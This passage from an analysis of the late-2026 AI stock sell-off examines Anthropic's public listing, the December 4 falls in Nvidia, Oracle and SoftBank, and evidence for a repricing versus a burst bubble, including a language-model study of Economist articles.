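The midterm elections are a weaker explanation. Democrats won both houses of Congress on November 3, and investors' expectations of stricter AI regulation may have contributed to the fall that week. However, the market had recovered most of its losses by November 11, when investors already knew the result.

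Anthropic's stock market debut mattered mainly because people expected so much from it. On November 19 the company sold shares to the public at $83 each, which valued it at about $1.5 trillion. The shares closed 17% higher that day and fell 9.1% the next. Chuck Carlson, an investment manager, told Reuters that he and many others had hoped the debut would clear away the doubts about AI. He also thought Nvidia might have just reported "one of the greatest quarters in corporate earnings history". *S&P 500 falls 10% from record, entering correction as AI trade unravels* (Nazareth, 2026) describes how investors returned to their doubts once the sale was over. The successful sale can't have caused those doubts, but it left investors with one less reason to wait before selling.

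On the day of the correction, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics. He had found the proof with Claude, the company's AI, and specialists in computer-checked proofs confirmed it the next day. Anthropic's shares did not recover on the news, and they briefly fell below $83 the following week.

This is understandable because mathematicians pay little for proofs and investors already knew that AI was good at mathematics. The proof was strong evidence of what AI can do, but it contained little information about how much Anthropic would earn or what interest rate investors should use to value those earnings.

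### The rebound and the falls of December 4

Shares rose again at the end of November. By December 1 the S&P 500 was 7% above its November 20 level, and Anthropic's share price had reached $110.76. One portfolio manager described the market to Reuters as "an elevator down and an elevator back up again". BlackRock, the world's largest asset manager, advised clients to buy more American shares because the fall had made them cheaper.

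On December 4, AI shares fell again. The Business Times' *Wall Street records sharp drop as Nvidia sparks fresh AI worries* (2026) reports that Nvidia lost 7.8% after the news site Semafor said the company would probably delay its quarterly filing with regulators. By then Huang was back as chief executive and had just testified before Congress. Oracle fell 9.5% to its lowest level in more than three years, and CoreWeave lost more than 11%.

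The Wall Street Journal had also reported that OpenAI was behind its own revenue targets for the fourth quarter. In Tokyo, shares in SoftBank, one of OpenAI's largest investors, went from a gain of 15% to a loss of 7% in one day, according to Newsday's *Drops for Nvidia and other AI stocks erase Wall Street's gain* (2026). The reported shortfall at OpenAI is more relevant to the bubble argument than Nvidia's problems, because so much of the borrowing and building depends on OpenAI's promises. But a company can miss an internal target while its revenue grows, and companies often set such targets high.

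Investors distinguished between companies more than they had on November 20. More shares in the S&P 500 rose than fell, and Anthropic gained 4.1%. The index ended the week about where it had started, roughly 7% below its October record, while the Nasdaq Composite was still about 12% below its own.

### A repricing or a burst bubble

In a repricing, investors change their forecasts or the return they require, while the businesses carry on much as before. When a bubble bursts, prices fall because no reasonable forecast supported the earlier ones. The two can look the same on a chart. *Stock market sell-off deepens as Anthropic slides* (Watkins, 2026) quotes a fund manager who called the American fall a "garden variety correction", but the size of a fall can't prove this. How customers, lenders and builders behave afterwards is better evidence.

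| Evidence | If it is a repricing | If a bubble has burst | Situation in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected earnings | Hold up | Fall sharply | Up 32% in South Korea since June |
| Price of AI computing | Stays high | Collapses as chips sit idle | Rising in October |
| AI companies' revenue | Keeps growing | Falls short of what they owe | OpenAI reportedly behind its targets |
| Borrowing | Costs more | Stops, and defaults spread | CoreWeave's yield above 16% in October |
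| Construction | Slows or continues | Companies cancel projects | Oracle tried to delay payments on one site |

On this evidence, the American fall looks more like a repricing so far, though the companies that borrowed most are in distress. China's STAR50 looks like a bubble, since hardly any realistic forecast could justify its peak. South Korea is harder to classify. Borrowing clearly drove prices too high, but its chipmakers had large profits, and whether the June prices were absurd depends on how long those profits last.

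The evidence could still change, because some of these signs appear late. Analysts usually cut their forecasts after prices have fallen, and a company with a long lease can keep paying rent for a data center it doesn't need. Minevich expects a wave of distressed and underused projects between 2028 and 2031. A rebound in share prices also does not rule out further falls. The Nasdaq Composite rallied by more than 30% several times after March 2000, but by October 2002 it had lost 78%.

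Statistical models don't remove this uncertainty. In November 2026, the researchers Marco Grotteria and Phillip Othen published an analysis based on language models that had processed about 486,000 articles from The Economist, dating back to 1843. It estimated a probability of about 97% that there was an AI bubble in September 2026. When the articles had pointed to a bubble in the past, they implied on average a 20% chance of a major crash within six months, but a crash followed only 5.7% of the time. The method is therefore better at detecting journalists' worries than at predicting investors' returns.
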